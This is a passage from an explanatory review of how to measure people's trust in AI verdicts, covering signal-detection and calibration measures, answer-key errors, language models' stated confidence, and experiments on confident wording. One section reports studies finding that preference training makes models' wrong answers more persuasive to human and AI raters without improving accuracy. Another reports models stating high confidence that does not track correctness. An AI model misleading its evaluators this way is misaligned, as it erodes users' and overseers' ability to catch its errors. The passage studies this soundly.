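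Pooling different people's answers can also make d′ too low. If two people both have a d′ of 1, but one is very ready to accept (c = −1) and the other is very reluctant (c = 1), their pooled answers give a d′ of 0.62. Calculating d′ for each person avoids this but requires many verdicts per person. With few verdicts, some people will accept all of the correct ones or none of the wrong ones, which gives no finite d′ because z is infinite at 100% and 0%.

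The usual remedy is to add half to the count and one to the total. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) did this when measuring how well people recognised AI teammates. In a study like that of Palod and colleagues, where each person saw four correct and four wrong answers, the correction turns a perfect record into acceptance rates of 90% for correct answers and 10% for wrong ones, so d′ cannot exceed 2.56, however skilled the person is. A statistical model that estimates all participants' rates together is usually better for studies this short.

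Some researchers prefer measures that don't assume bell curves. *Towards a Signal Detection Based Measure for Assessing Information Quality* (2025), for example, measures discrimination with the index A′ and readiness with B″D. But these indices also depend on assumptions, because a single pair of rates can't show how plausibility is distributed.

### Measures for stated probabilities

Asking people how likely each verdict is to be correct can help explain a change in c. If confident wording makes verdicts seem more plausible, the stated probabilities should rise, but they should stay the same if it only makes people willing to accept less plausible verdicts.

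Three common ways to score such probabilities can give completely different results, as four invented readers illustrate. All four see the 1,000 verdicts from the earlier example. The AI sounds confident about 740 of them, of which 76% are correct, and less confident about the other 260, of which 54% are correct. Each reader gives one probability to all of the confident verdicts and one to all of the others.

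| Reader | Probability given to confident verdicts | Probability given to the others | Mean belief minus accuracy | Expected calibration error | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 70% | 70% | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Ben | 76% | 54% | 0 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Carla | 90% | 13% | 0 | 21 points | 0.60 |
| Dev | 99% | 98% | 29 points | 29 points | 0.60 |

*Mean belief minus accuracy* is the average stated probability minus the share of verdicts that are correct. It is the closest counterpart to E for probabilities, and opposite errors cancel in it, as they do in E. Carla rates the confident verdicts 14 points too high and the others 41 points too low. Her average still comes out right because there are more confident verdicts.

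*Expected calibration error* prevents this cancelling. The researcher groups verdicts with similar stated probabilities, finds the absolute difference between the average probability and the share correct in each group, and averages these differences, weighted by group size. This measure detects Carla's miscalibration, but it gives Ana the same perfect score as Ben. Ana rates every verdict at 70%, which is accurate overall but doesn't help in deciding which verdicts to accept.

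The calibration error also depends on how the researcher groups the verdicts, and small groups inflate it. In a group of 20 verdicts that each have a 70% chance of being correct, chance alone moves the share correct away from 70% by about 8 percentage points on average. The calculation ignores the direction of these gaps, so they don't cancel out, and even a perfectly calibrated reader will seem miscalibrated in a small study.

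*Area under the curve* (AUC) measures discrimination. It is the probability that the reader rated a randomly chosen correct verdict higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting a tie as half. For Ben, the correct verdict gets the higher rating in 32% of pairs, the wrong one in 12%, and 56% are ties, so his AUC is 0.32 + 0.56/2 = 0.60. The curve in the name plots h against f for every possible cut-off. If plausibility follows bell curves with equal spread for correct and wrong verdicts, d′ equals √2·z(AUC), so the d′ of 0.78 in the wording example corresponds to an AUC of about 0.71.

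AUC depends only on the order of the ratings. Dev considers nearly every verdict certain to be correct, but he has the same AUC as Ben because he is very slightly less sure about the group that deserves less confidence. Someone with Dev's beliefs would accept every verdict under almost any weighting of wrong acceptances against wrong rejections. To describe how people's beliefs relate to the facts, a study should report AUC with at least one of the other two measures.

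### The share of accepted verdicts that are wrong

False trust, the share of accepted verdicts that are wrong, equals (1 − a)f/A. In the wording example, it rises from 23% with neutral wording to 27% with confident wording.

The false-trust rate, the share of accepted verdicts that are wrong, is a poor way to judge readers. If the AI is wrong 30% of the time, a person who accepts everything and a person who accepts half at random both have a false-trust rate of 30%. If the AI were 95% accurate, both rates would fall to 5%, even though neither person had become better at spotting errors. Extreme caution also lowers the rate. Someone who accepts a single verdict that happens to be correct has a rate of 0%, even after rejecting 699 other correct verdicts.

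### Whether the justification helps people check

None of the measures so far accounts for what the reader would have decided without the justification. A reader may correctly reject a wrong answer because the justification exposed the mistake, or because the answer was obviously wrong anyway. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure called *balanced verifiability*, or v_bal, to separate these cases.

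A rater first judges each answer without its justification. This sorts the answers into four cells, according to whether the answer is correct and whether the rater judged it correctly. The same rater or a different one then judges the answers with their justifications, and v_bal is the share of these second judgements that are correct, averaged over the four cells. The invented figures below match the confident wording in the earlier example.

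| Verdict | Judgement without the justification | Number | Judged correctly with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Accepted | 560 | 97.5% |
| Correct | Rejected | 140 | 85% |
| Wrong | Rejected | 120 | 35% |
| Wrong | Accepted | 180 | 10% |

The average of the four percentages is 57%. Most of the harm is in the third row, where people had spotted the error themselves but most changed their minds because of the justification. The overall f of 80% doesn't show this.

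v_bal weights each cell equally, however many verdicts it contains, because, as Zhu and colleagues explain, if a model is right 90% of the time, a rater who accepts everything is also right 90% of the time. That rater scores 100% in the two cells where the model is right and 0% in the two where it is wrong, which averages to a v_bal of 50%, the same as a coin toss.

A rater who ignores the justifications and repeats every earlier judgement also scores 50%, as intended. But people are not that consistent. Suppose they ignore the justifications, judge each verdict afresh, and make unrelated mistakes the second time. They would again accept 80% of correct verdicts and 60% of wrong ones, so v_bal would be 60% even though the justifications had not helped. A score slightly above 50% therefore means little without a comparison group that judges the answers twice without seeing any justifications.

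Equal weighting also makes an accurate model's score sensitive to a small number of answers. On one set of competition mathematics problems, the model Qwen3 was right 98% of the time, so half of its score depended on the 2% of answers it got wrong.

Zhu and colleagues found that v_bal did not reliably rise as models became more accurate, but they calculated it with AI raters. They checked these raters against 19 undergraduates who judged answers to 40 mathematics problems. Agreement was moderate, at about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The students were right 83.6% of the time without justifications and 80.9% with them, but no student judged the same answer both with and without a justification. The published scores are therefore mainly evidence about how AI raters respond to justifications.

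### Measures based on changed answers

A more common way to account for what people would have done alone is to have them answer first, show them the AI's answer, and let them revise. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used this kind of step-by-step procedure. Three measures come from it:

- The *switch fraction* is the share of initial disagreements in which the person changes to the AI's answer.
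- *Relative AI reliance* (RAIR) is the share of cases in which the person changes to the AI's answer, out of those where the person was wrong and the AI was right.
- *Relative self-reliance* (RSR) is the share of cases in which the person keeps their answer, out of those where the person was right and the AI was wrong.

Schemmer and colleagues (2023) proposed RAIR and RSR, and *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces their definitions. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) explains that both should ideally equal 1. The two rates of about 64% that Chanda and colleagues found for physicians are a RAIR and an RSR.

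All three measures leave out cases where a person's first answer already matches the AI's. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) argues that such agreement doesn't clearly show reliance. Excluding these cases seems to lose little. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked 283 people to predict whether students would drop out of university. Participants whose first choice matched the AI's almost never changed it, and such switches made up 0.68% of cases.

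The switch fraction doesn't show whether the switches were right, but RAIR and RSR do. For questions with two options, they equal h and 1 − f, calculated only on the disagreements. In *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026), participants predicted people's incomes and then saw predictions from three AI models.

| Income predictions | All three models agreed | Two against one |
|---|---|---|
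| Switch fraction | 84% | 44% |
| RAIR | 90% | 46% |
| RSR | 21% | 60% |

When the models agreed, people corrected far more of their own mistakes and gave up far more of their own correct answers. This was mostly a change in readiness to accept. Calculated from these averages, c falls from about 0.2 to −1.0, while d′ rises only from 0.15 to 0.48. Some of the extra readiness was probably sensible, since agreement between models is evidence that an answer is right. The researchers also didn't choose when the models would agree, so the two columns cover different cases.

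Leaving out cases where people initially agreed with the AI can reverse the apparent direction of a bias. Across the ten datasets of Berger and colleagues, people who disagreed with the AI adopted its answer 34% of the time when it was right and kept their own 80% of the time when it was wrong. That gives a c of about 0.6, which suggests reluctance to accept. If we include the cases where they initially agreed and assume they kept those answers, a rough calculation from the published averages shows that they accepted about 82% of the AI's correct answers and 55% of its wrong ones. The resulting c of about −0.5 suggests readiness to accept. The results differ because people resisted changing their answers but had often made the same mistakes as the AI.

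Asking people to answer first may change how they behave. Spillner and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people who had to answer first were less likely to agree with the AI. The method can also leave few cases to measure. In Tsuchiya and Baba's study, people were right 64% of the time and the AI was right 70% of the time. At those rates, 50 questions would give about 13 cases for RAIR and 10 for RSR if the person's mistakes and the AI's were unrelated.

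The main limitation is that people need to have an answer of their own, which Guo and colleagues explicitly assume in their framework. A shopper whose agent reports that it has submitted a return has no first answer beyond a guess at how often such agents succeed. For reports like that, it is better to compare people who see only the verdict with people who also see a justification.

### Errors in the answer key

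Every measure that distinguishes correct verdicts from wrong ones depends on the researcher's answer key, and answer keys contain mistakes. Suppose an AI gives 1,000 verdicts, 900 of them correct, and the key mislabels a random 5% of the verdicts.

| | Key marks it correct | Key marks it wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 855 | 45 | 900 |
| Wrong verdicts | 5 | 95 | 100 |
| Total | 860 | 140 | 1,000 |

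Suppose 900 of 1,000 AI verdicts are correct, but a study measures the AI's accuracy as 86%. Someone who judged every verdict perfectly would accept 90% of them, and the study would wrongly report an excess of 4 percentage points.

The effect on f is much worse. Of the 140 verdicts marked wrong in the key, 45 are actually correct, and the perfect reader accepts all 45. This reader would therefore appear to miss 32% of errors. At a true accuracy of 95%, half of the verdicts marked wrong would be correct. f avoids the ceiling on E, but it becomes very sensitive to label mistakes as models improve.

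A researcher who knows how reliable the key is can correct the accuracy figure. Let q₁ be the share of correct verdicts that the key marks correct, and q₀ the share of wrong verdicts that it marks wrong. The correction that Lee and colleagues recommend for AI graders, which dates from 1978, is

true accuracy = (measured accuracy + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Here the result is (0.86 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.90. Estimating q₀ and q₁ requires a sample of carefully checked verdicts. In one example with a less reliable grader, it took about 200 checked cases to narrow the uncertainty to a range of 10 points.

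The formula corrects a but not h or f. The most efficient way to correct h and f is to recheck every verdict that the key marks as wrong. In the example, rechecking those 140 of the 1,000 verdicts would find 45 of the 50 bad labels.

Mistakes in the answer key can match the AI's mistakes. If the AI and whoever wrote the answer key relied on the same outdated textbook, the key will mark some wrong verdicts as correct. Measured accuracy is then too high, so the study understates how much people over-accept. Rechecking only the verdicts marked wrong would miss these cases, so it helps to recheck a random sample of those marked correct as well.

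### Choosing a measure

If a study publishes how many correct and how many wrong verdicts people accepted and rejected, readers can calculate the first five measures in this table. The others require stated probabilities or a judgement made without seeing the justification or the AI's answer.

| Measure | What it is for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Excess acceptance (E) | Comparing how many verdicts people accept with how many are correct | Can't exceed 1 − a, and the two kinds of mistake cancel |
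| False-acceptance rate (f) | Finding the share of errors that people miss | Zero for someone who rejects everything; very sensitive to label mistakes when accuracy is high |
| Discrimination (d′) | Measuring how well people tell correct verdicts from wrong ones | Assumes bell curves with equal spread |
| Criterion (c) | Measuring how ready people are to accept | Can't separate lower standards from greater plausibility |
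| False trust | Estimating how many accepted verdicts are wrong | Falls whenever the AI improves |
| Mean belief minus accuracy | Finding overall overconfidence or underconfidence | Overestimates and underestimates cancel |
| Expected calibration error | Checking whether stated probabilities match the facts | Perfect for someone who gives every verdict the average probability; too high in small samples |
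| Area under the curve (AUC) | Checking whether people rate correct verdicts higher than wrong ones | Ignores how high or low the probabilities are |
| Balanced verifiability (v_bal) | Testing whether justifications help people check verdicts | Inconsistent judgements can raise it; depends on very few errors when accuracy is high |
| Switch fraction | Measuring how often opposing advice changes an answer | Counts good and bad changes alike |
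| RAIR and RSR | Measuring how often people switch or stay when they should | Require a first answer, and leave out mistakes that the person shares with the AI |

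## What a model's stated confidence is worth and what training does to it

In the invented example from earlier, the AI was right 76% of the time when it sounded confident and 54% of the time when it didn't, so a reader should have found its confident verdicts 22 percentage points more believable. For a real model, someone has to measure that difference, and it can be zero or negative.

### Probabilities, numbers and words

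A language model's "confidence" can mean three things. The model calculates its *internal probability* as it writes. For example, before it answers A, B, C or D, it assigns a probability to each letter. Its *stated number* is text, such as "90%", that it writes when asked how sure it is. A *verbal phrase*, such as "almost certainly", is also text. Users normally see only the text, which may not match the internal probability.

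Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Fails*, tested five models on 500 multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams. In one test they replaced the correct option with "insufficient information". LLaMA-3, a small open model, gave its chosen letter an average internal probability of 28%, barely above the 25% of a blind guess among four options, but its stated confidence was 97%. GPT-4o's two figures were much closer, at 88% and 86%, but it picked the right option only 38% of the time.

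Models can also choose the wrong phrase for a number they already have. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) gave nine models sets of simulated risk estimates. For each set, the models chose one phrase for how likely the event was and another for how certain the estimate was. A score from 0 to 1 measured mainly whether stronger phrases went with higher values. GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 on likelihood but 0.37 on certainty. For certainty, every model tended to choose "somewhat certain" or "somewhat uncertain". Putting the exact figures in the prompt didn't help, so the difficulty was in choosing the words. The certainty scores depend on the scoring method, and GPT-5.4 scores 0.57 under another reasonable method. GPT-5.4's likelihood phrases came within 8 points, on average, of the values that experts attach to them. Most of the other models missed by 24 to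 41 points.

A model's wording can match its internal confidence and still mislead. *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) estimated internal confidence by sampling 20 more answers to the same question and counting how many supported each claim. Another AI then rated how decisively the model had worded the claim. If 60% of the answers support a claim and the wording sounds 90% sure, the mismatch is 30 points. A model that repeats the same mistake in all 20 answers would therefore score perfectly if it sounded certain. The wording of the 16 models tested matched their internal confidence poorly, and a general instruction to express uncertainty helped only slightly. The paper also found that methods for bringing confidence closer to accuracy can make this match worse.

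### The same confidence on easy and hard tasks

On the medical questions in their original form, GPT-4o said it was 91% sure on average and was right 78% of the time. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, 2026) asked the same model to match three short exam answers about happiness to their writers, aged 17, 28 and 45. It said it was 86% sure and was right 25% of the time, when guessing would average 33%. Its accuracy was 53 points lower than on the medical questions, but its confidence was only 5 points lower. A researcher with only one of these results would conclude either that GPT-4o is mildly overconfident or that its confidence is worthless, depending on the task.

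If a model states high confidence on every question, its confidence will look reasonable on easy questions but far too high on hard ones. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult expert-level questions, and found expected calibration errors of 47 to 85 points.

Tahermazandarani and colleagues tried to lower the models' confidence by adding warnings to the medical questions. In the strongest warning, they wrote that there might not be enough information to make a diagnosis with certainty and instructed the model to answer cautiously if unsure.

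| Model | Accuracy, no warning | Stated confidence, no warning | Accuracy, strongest warning | Stated confidence, strongest warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82.8% | 80.9% | 83.6% | 79.8% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 90.9% | 80.4% | 89.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 70.6% | 90.1% | 68.2% | 86.0% |
| LLaMA-3 | 75.0% | 90.8% | 75.0% | 89.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 49.8% | 98.7% | 49.6% | 97.1% |

According to the study's abstract, accuracy fell as uncertainty increased, but the table shows almost no change. No change would be expected, because the warnings removed nothing from the questions. A model may have kept its confidence steady because the question was still answerable.

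Removing the correct option is a better test. When it was removed, GPT-5's average stated confidence fell from 81% to 69%, GPT-4o's fell from 91% to 86%, and LLaMA-3's rose from 91% to 97%. All five models usually chose one of the remaining wrong options. Part of the reason may be that "insufficient information" described a question with no correct option less accurately than "none of these" would have.

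In Wang and colleagues' experiment, models could decline to answer. A correct answer earned one point, a wrong answer lost the number of points stated in the prompt, and declining scored zero. With a penalty of λ, a model should answer only if its chance of being right is at least λ/(1 + λ). The same threshold applies to a reader deciding whether to accept a verdict, if a false acceptance loses λ points and a false rejection loses one. At a penalty of 10, the threshold is 91%. The researchers varied the penalty from 0.1 to 100, and the models kept answering nearly every question with about the same stated confidence. A reader therefore can't assume that an AI's decision to give a verdict reflects how serious a mistake would be.

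Wang and colleagues then applied the threshold themselves, discarding any answer whose stated confidence was below it. This raised every model's score at penalties of 10 or more, which they take as evidence that the stated confidence is useful. But all ten scores were still below zero, so a model that declined every question would have scored higher.

### Whether a surer answer is a better one

Overconfidence does less damage if the model is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. Readers could learn to discount the stated confidence of a model that gives 95% when its chance of being right is 70%, and 85% when its chance is 40%. Gemini-3-Flash showed a weak form of this pattern on Humanity's Last Exam. Its stated confidence averaged 89%, and the published figures imply that it was right about 39% of the time. When Wang and colleagues discarded its least confident answers, the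 rest were more accurate, with an average of 53% correct over all possible cut-offs.

Lee's six models mostly failed this test. The table's correlation compares a model's confidence in each answer with whether that answer was correct. It would be 0 if the two were unrelated and 1 if they matched perfectly. The first two columns of figures come from the plainest version of the task, and the correlation combines four versions with slightly different prompts.

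| Model | Correct | Average stated confidence | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% | +0.12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% | −0.14 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% | −0.02 |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% | −0.21 |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 86% | −0.27 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% | +0.02 |

Only Claude Fable 5 was more confident when it was right, and the relationship was weak. Lee's figures imply that its accuracy was about 6 points higher when its stated confidence was ten points higher, whereas GPT-4o's accuracy was about 16 points lower for the same increase. DeepSeek V4 stated nearly the same confidence every time, so its confidence could have carried little information about particular answers.

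GPT-5.6 Sol resembles Ana in the previous section, who rated every verdict at 70%. Its confidence was right on average but didn't help in deciding which answers to believe. Comparing confidence across models would have been misleading, because the least accurate model was the most confident and the most accurate model was among the least confident.

These correlations may not be typical, because Lee used only three texts on one topic and chose them for their misleading style. The 17-year-old's answer was the most formal, and most of the models attributed it to an adult. A model that relies on a misleading cue will be most confident when it is wrong. The correlations were also calculated as if the three answers in a session were independent, but each label could be used only once, so one mistake always caused another. This makes the small positive result for Claude Fable 5 less certain than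 it looks.

GPT-5 did better on the medical questions, where about 20% of its errors came with high confidence, compared with 83% of GPT-4o's. That is encouraging, but a model that said "80%" every time would also make few high-confidence errors.

### How the question is asked

Studies disagree partly because they ask models for their confidence in different ways. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) showed six open models a multiple-choice exam question with a proposed answer and asked how likely that answer was to be correct. The same answer appeared either as the model's own earlier reply or as part of the user's message.

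The models were more confident when the answer appeared to be their own. The difference averaged 16 points for internal probabilities, 18 for stated percentages and 27 for verbal phrases, which the researchers converted to numbers. For stated percentages, it was 1.5 points for the larger Llama model and 35 for the larger Qwen model.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest presenting a model's answer as the user's before asking the model how confident it is. In their tests, this cut calibration error by 10 to 26 points on average, depending on the type of confidence. The benefit in ordinary use may be smaller. They asked about all four options for every question, so three-quarters of the proposed answers were wrong, and almost anything that lowered confidence would have improved calibration. A model normally reports its confidence only in the option it prefers, which is right much more often.

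### How training changes confidence

Developers train a language model to predict text, then turn it into an assistant through further stages called *post-training*. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared each of their models before and after post-training, using internal probabilities. Accuracy rose by about 4 points on average, but calibration error rose by 13 points. In the smaller Qwen model, the error rose from 4 points to 24. Formatting the questions as a chat added another 3 points on average, so most of the increase came from post-training itself.

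But training can also improve confidence if it rewards the right thing. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, had a model answer factual questions and state a probability p that its answer was correct. The reward was 2p − p² for a correct answer and −p² for a wrong one. If the model's true chance of being right is q, its expected reward is

q(2p − p²) − (1 − q)p² = 2qp − p²

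which is highest when p = q. A model with a 70% chance of being right earns 0.49 on average by saying 70% and 0.40 by saying 100%, so honesty pays better than bluffing. The highest possible reward is q², so the model also gains by being right more often.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 34.5% | 35.8% |
| Expected calibration error | 38.3 points | 4.9 points |
| Errors made with confidence above 70% | 88.6% | 3.9% |
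| Brier score | 0.504 | 0.166 |

The *Brier score* shows that the model's confidence became informative. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting a correct answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. A model that said "36%" every time would do just as well on the first three rows, but its Brier score would be about 0.23. The trained model scored 0.166, so it must have given higher probabilities to answers that were more likely to be correct. Before training, the model's score was more than double the constant answer's.

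The same researchers trained a model to insert a marker of doubt in the middle of its reasoning. The share of wrong answers that came with a marker rose from 38% to 59%. Accuracy also rose, from 18% to 29%, but this probably had little to do with self-knowledge. Before training, the model gave a final answer in the required format only 59% of the time, and afterwards it nearly always did.

Ordinary post-training made the six open models more overconfident, but training another model with a reward for accurate probabilities made its confidence much more useful on factual questions. Readers usually don't know which kind of training a model has had.

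### Whether training makes wrong answers more convincing

Training can also change the arguments a model gives for its answers. If training rewards responses that people approve of, a model could get a higher reward by becoming more accurate or by becoming more persuasive when it is wrong.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports an early experiment on how training affects people's judgments of a model's output. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to produce responses that people rate highly. Participants had three to ten minutes to judge whether an output was correct, and the outputs came from models before and after this training. The models answered questions about a long passage or wrote programs. Training made them better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong outputs that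 people accepted as correct rose by 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programs. The study covers only two tasks and models that are now old, and people with more time might have caught more of the errors.

Zhu and colleagues followed two more recent open models through the stages of post-training, using AI raters instead of people. In the first stage, *supervised fine-tuning*, a model learns to imitate example responses. In the next, *preference optimisation*, it learns to favour the kind of response that won when two were compared. The table shows one model, Tulu3.1-8B, on grade-school mathematics problems. The last two columns give the share of wrong answers that raters caught when they saw the justification, and v_bal is the average of these two figures and the matching two for correct answers.

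| Stage | Accuracy | v_bal | Caught, if missed without the justification | Caught, if also caught without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before post-training | 32.4% | 0.737 | 70.3% | 89.7% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 65.9% | 0.854 | 71.7% | 87.2% |
| Preference optimisation | 82.2% | 0.823 | 60.2% | 82.4% |
| Released model | 88.2% | 0.839 | 65.6% | 83.0% |

Accuracy rose by 56 points and v_bal by 10, though Zhu and colleagues say that v_bal changed little. For both models on all four question sets, v_bal ended 5 to 13 points higher than it started.

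In this example, that gain came entirely from correct answers. On average across the published rates, the raters accepted about 67% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones before post-training, and 94% and 26% afterwards. In the terms of the previous section, d′ rose from about 1.3 to 2.2, so the raters became better at telling correct answers from wrong ones. They also became more willing to accept answers, as c fell from 0.2 to −0.4.

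After preference optimisation, however, raters caught 60.2% of wrong answers with the justification that they had missed without it, down from 71.7%. Zhu and colleagues suggest that this stage makes all responses more fluent and so hides signs of error. The drop by itself is weak evidence, because with 200 questions per set there were only about 68 wrong answers before this stage and 36 after it, and those 36 may have been on harder questions. The pattern across question sets is more persuasive. In all eight comparisons, raters were 2 to 6 points less likely after preference optimisation to catch an error with the justification when they had caught it without one.

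Zhu and colleagues also compared seven models of different sizes and found that the more accurate ones tended to have lower v_bal. On the grade-school problems, DeepSeek-V3 was right 96% of the time and had a v_bal of 0.569, while Llama3.1-8B was right 78% of the time and had a v_bal of 0.804. One exception was Llama4-Maverick, which was right 90% of the time on a set of competition problems but had the highest v_bal of all, 0.833.

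On the mathematics problems, too, half of a very accurate model's score depends on a handful of errors, as with Qwen3 in the previous section. The factual questions provide more errors, but their grading may be unreliable. A program looked for the letter of the chosen option and marked the response wrong if it couldn't find one. Grok-4 scored only 72% on a broad set of exam questions, while DeepSeek-V3 scored 83%. When raters saw Grok-4's justifications, they accepted most of its answers that had been marked wrong, even when they had rejected them without the justification. Some of those answers may have been correct but badly formatted, in which case the raters were right to accept them.

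The AI raters are another source of doubt. When they judged mathematics answers without seeing a justification or reasoning first, they were right 55% of the time, and their agreement with the 19 students was close to zero (0.065). Letting them reason first raised their accuracy to 85% and the agreement to 0.48. Zhu and colleagues therefore let the raters reason when they saw only the answer, but had them respond immediately when they also saw the justification, because their agreement with the students was about as high that way (0.50). A rater might then accept an error it had caught earlier because it responded without reasoning first, even if the justification wasn't especially convincing.

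The students judged only mathematics answers, so the results on factual questions were not checked with people. The experiment by Wen and colleagues had human participants but covered only one kind of training, on older models. Preference training plausibly makes errors harder to catch, but none of these studies has shown this with people and current models.

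## Experiments that change only the stated confidence

Post-training can change an AI's accuracy, arguments and tone at once, so comparing models before and after it doesn't show the effect of tone alone. To measure that effect, a researcher can show different people the same verdict with randomly chosen wording, such as "I am sure" or "I am not sure". Each wording then comes with about the same mix of correct and wrong verdicts, so any difference in acceptance too large to be chance is due to the wording.

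The invented comparison of neutral and confident wording in an earlier section changed only the stated confidence. Real experiments are harder to compare, partly because researchers have measured different outcomes: beliefs, yes-or-no judgements, agreement ratings and slider positions.

### One answer with nine justifications

Steyvers and colleagues ran the most detailed of these experiments. Each of their 301 participants saw 40 AI answers and estimated the probability that each was correct. Of these participants, 122 saw the ordinary explanations of three models, and 179 saw explanations with altered wording and length. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o (actually the smaller "mini" version, going by the model identifier) answered short trivia questions.

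The researchers produced the altered explanations by fixing the answer and asking the model to explain why it was "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure" of it. They combined these three levels of confidence with three lengths. The long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. The shortest version, at about nine words, stated the confidence without giving reasons, as in "I am not sure that the answer is [A]."

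Each participant saw a question once, in one of the nine versions. The researchers made sure every question appeared about equally often in each version, so that no version would have more of the hard questions. For each of the exam models, 60 people made 2,400 judgements, or about 270 per version. That is less than one judgement for each version of each question, so the results are averages over many questions.

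People rated "somewhat sure" answers as more likely to be correct than "not sure" ones, and "sure" answers as more likely still. Both differences appeared with all three models, and each had a Bayes factor above 100, meaning the data were more than 100 times as likely if the wording mattered as if it didn't. People's responses varied, though. The correlation between two participants' average ratings of the nine versions was about 0.55 for the exam questions and 0.34 for the trivia questions.

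People also found long explanations more convincing than short ones, and short ones more convincing than a bare statement, but the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The area under the curve (AUC), which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect discrimination, was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for bare statements. The Bayes factor for that difference was 0.23, which is moderate evidence that length did not affect discrimination.

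Steyvers and colleagues conclude that people read the explanations superficially and used their length as a cue. People who read carefully but didn't know enough to evaluate the argument could have produced the same result. Participants typically expected to score 30–45% on these exam topics without help. Those who rated their own knowledge of a topic above 50% judged GPT-3.5's answers about as well as everyone else (AUC 0.60 versus 0.58).

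### Matching the wording to the model's confidence

People who saw the models' ordinary explanations distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.59 to 0.60, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' internal probabilities. Little of the useful information in those probabilities reached the reader.

Part of that gap may come from how the researchers counted ties. The usual method gives half credit when a right answer and a wrong one get the same rating, but the formula printed in the paper gives none. People often repeat round numbers such as 80%, so ties are probably much more common in their ratings than in a model's probabilities. If the analysis followed the printed formula, it underestimated how well people could tell right answers from wrong ones.

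Steyvers and colleagues then asked what would happen if the wording depended on the model's internal probability, p. They used two cut-offs, θ₁ and θ₂:

- "not sure" if p is at most θ₁
- "somewhat sure" if p is above θ₁ but at most θ₂
- "sure" if p is above θ₂

For GPT-3.5 the cut-offs were 65% and 75%, so an answer with an internal probability of 60% would come with "I am not sure".

The researchers reanalysed the judgements in which the random wording happened to match this rule, roughly a third of the total. They did not show anyone an AI that consistently followed it.

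| Model | AUC, internal probability | AUC, people, ordinary wording | AUC, people, matched wording | Calibration error, ordinary wording | Calibration error, matched wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.69 | 26.4 points | 15.0 points |
| PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 29.1 points | 22.5 points |
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.69 | 16.5 points | 11.1 points |

Both measures improved for all three models. If people believe surer wording more and the model's internal probabilities are higher for right answers, discrimination improves almost automatically. Ben, the invented reader who judged answers only by whether the AI sounded confident, had an AUC of 0.60. If a researcher had assigned the wording at random, his AUC would have dropped to 0.50, because the wording would have been unrelated to correctness.

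The published improvement is probably too large, because the researchers chose the cut-offs that gave the best combination of the two measures on the same data they used to report the results. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried, GPT-3.5's AUC was 0.649 and its calibration error was 20.3 points. Cut-offs chosen at random from those would therefore have achieved, on average, a little over half the improvement in the table.

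A live test might also give a different result if the phrases appeared in different proportions. These participants saw the three phrases about equally often, which made the contrast easy to notice. Doubtful answers were unusually common in the experiment because GPT-4o answered only about 63% of its trivia questions correctly, compared with 85% of the larger sample they came from. In ordinary use, an AI that followed the rule would probably say "I am sure" most of the time, and people might react differently to an occasional "I am not sure".

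More than the tone also changed. When a model has to explain why it is unsure, it may come up with reasons for doubt. For example, one question was what two carts have in common just after they collide and stick together. The model correctly answered A, velocity, but in the short "not sure" version, GPT-3.5 wrote that the carts might have different velocities and ended by giving D as the correct answer. A reader who then doubted A was responding to the contradiction as well as the hesitant tone.

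A further experiment with 81 people reduced this problem. The researchers gave GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 their own ordinary explanations and asked them to rewrite these to sound more or less sure. For the cart question, the "not sure" rewrite kept the original argument almost word for word. Matching the wording to the model's internal probability again raised people's AUC, to 0.68 for GPT-3.5 and 0.69 for PaLM 2. If the other rewrites were as faithful as that one, tone alone can change what people believe.

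All of these results concern beliefs and don't show how much the wording changed acceptance.

### Which findings depend on the models

GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o mini are several generations old, but that matters little for the finding that people believe "I am sure" more than "I am not sure", because any model could produce those sentences. However, people who have used AI systems for years might take such phrases more or less seriously than these participants did.

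How much people overestimate an AI depends heavily on the model. GPT-3.5 answered 63% of the full set of exam questions correctly, while DeepSeek-V3 answered 83% of the sample that Zhu and colleagues drew from the same set. Someone who gives every answer an 80% chance of being right would be 17 points too optimistic about GPT-3.5 and 3 points too pessimistic about DeepSeek-V3. A study with a newer model could therefore find no overestimation, even if people's opinion of AI has not changed.

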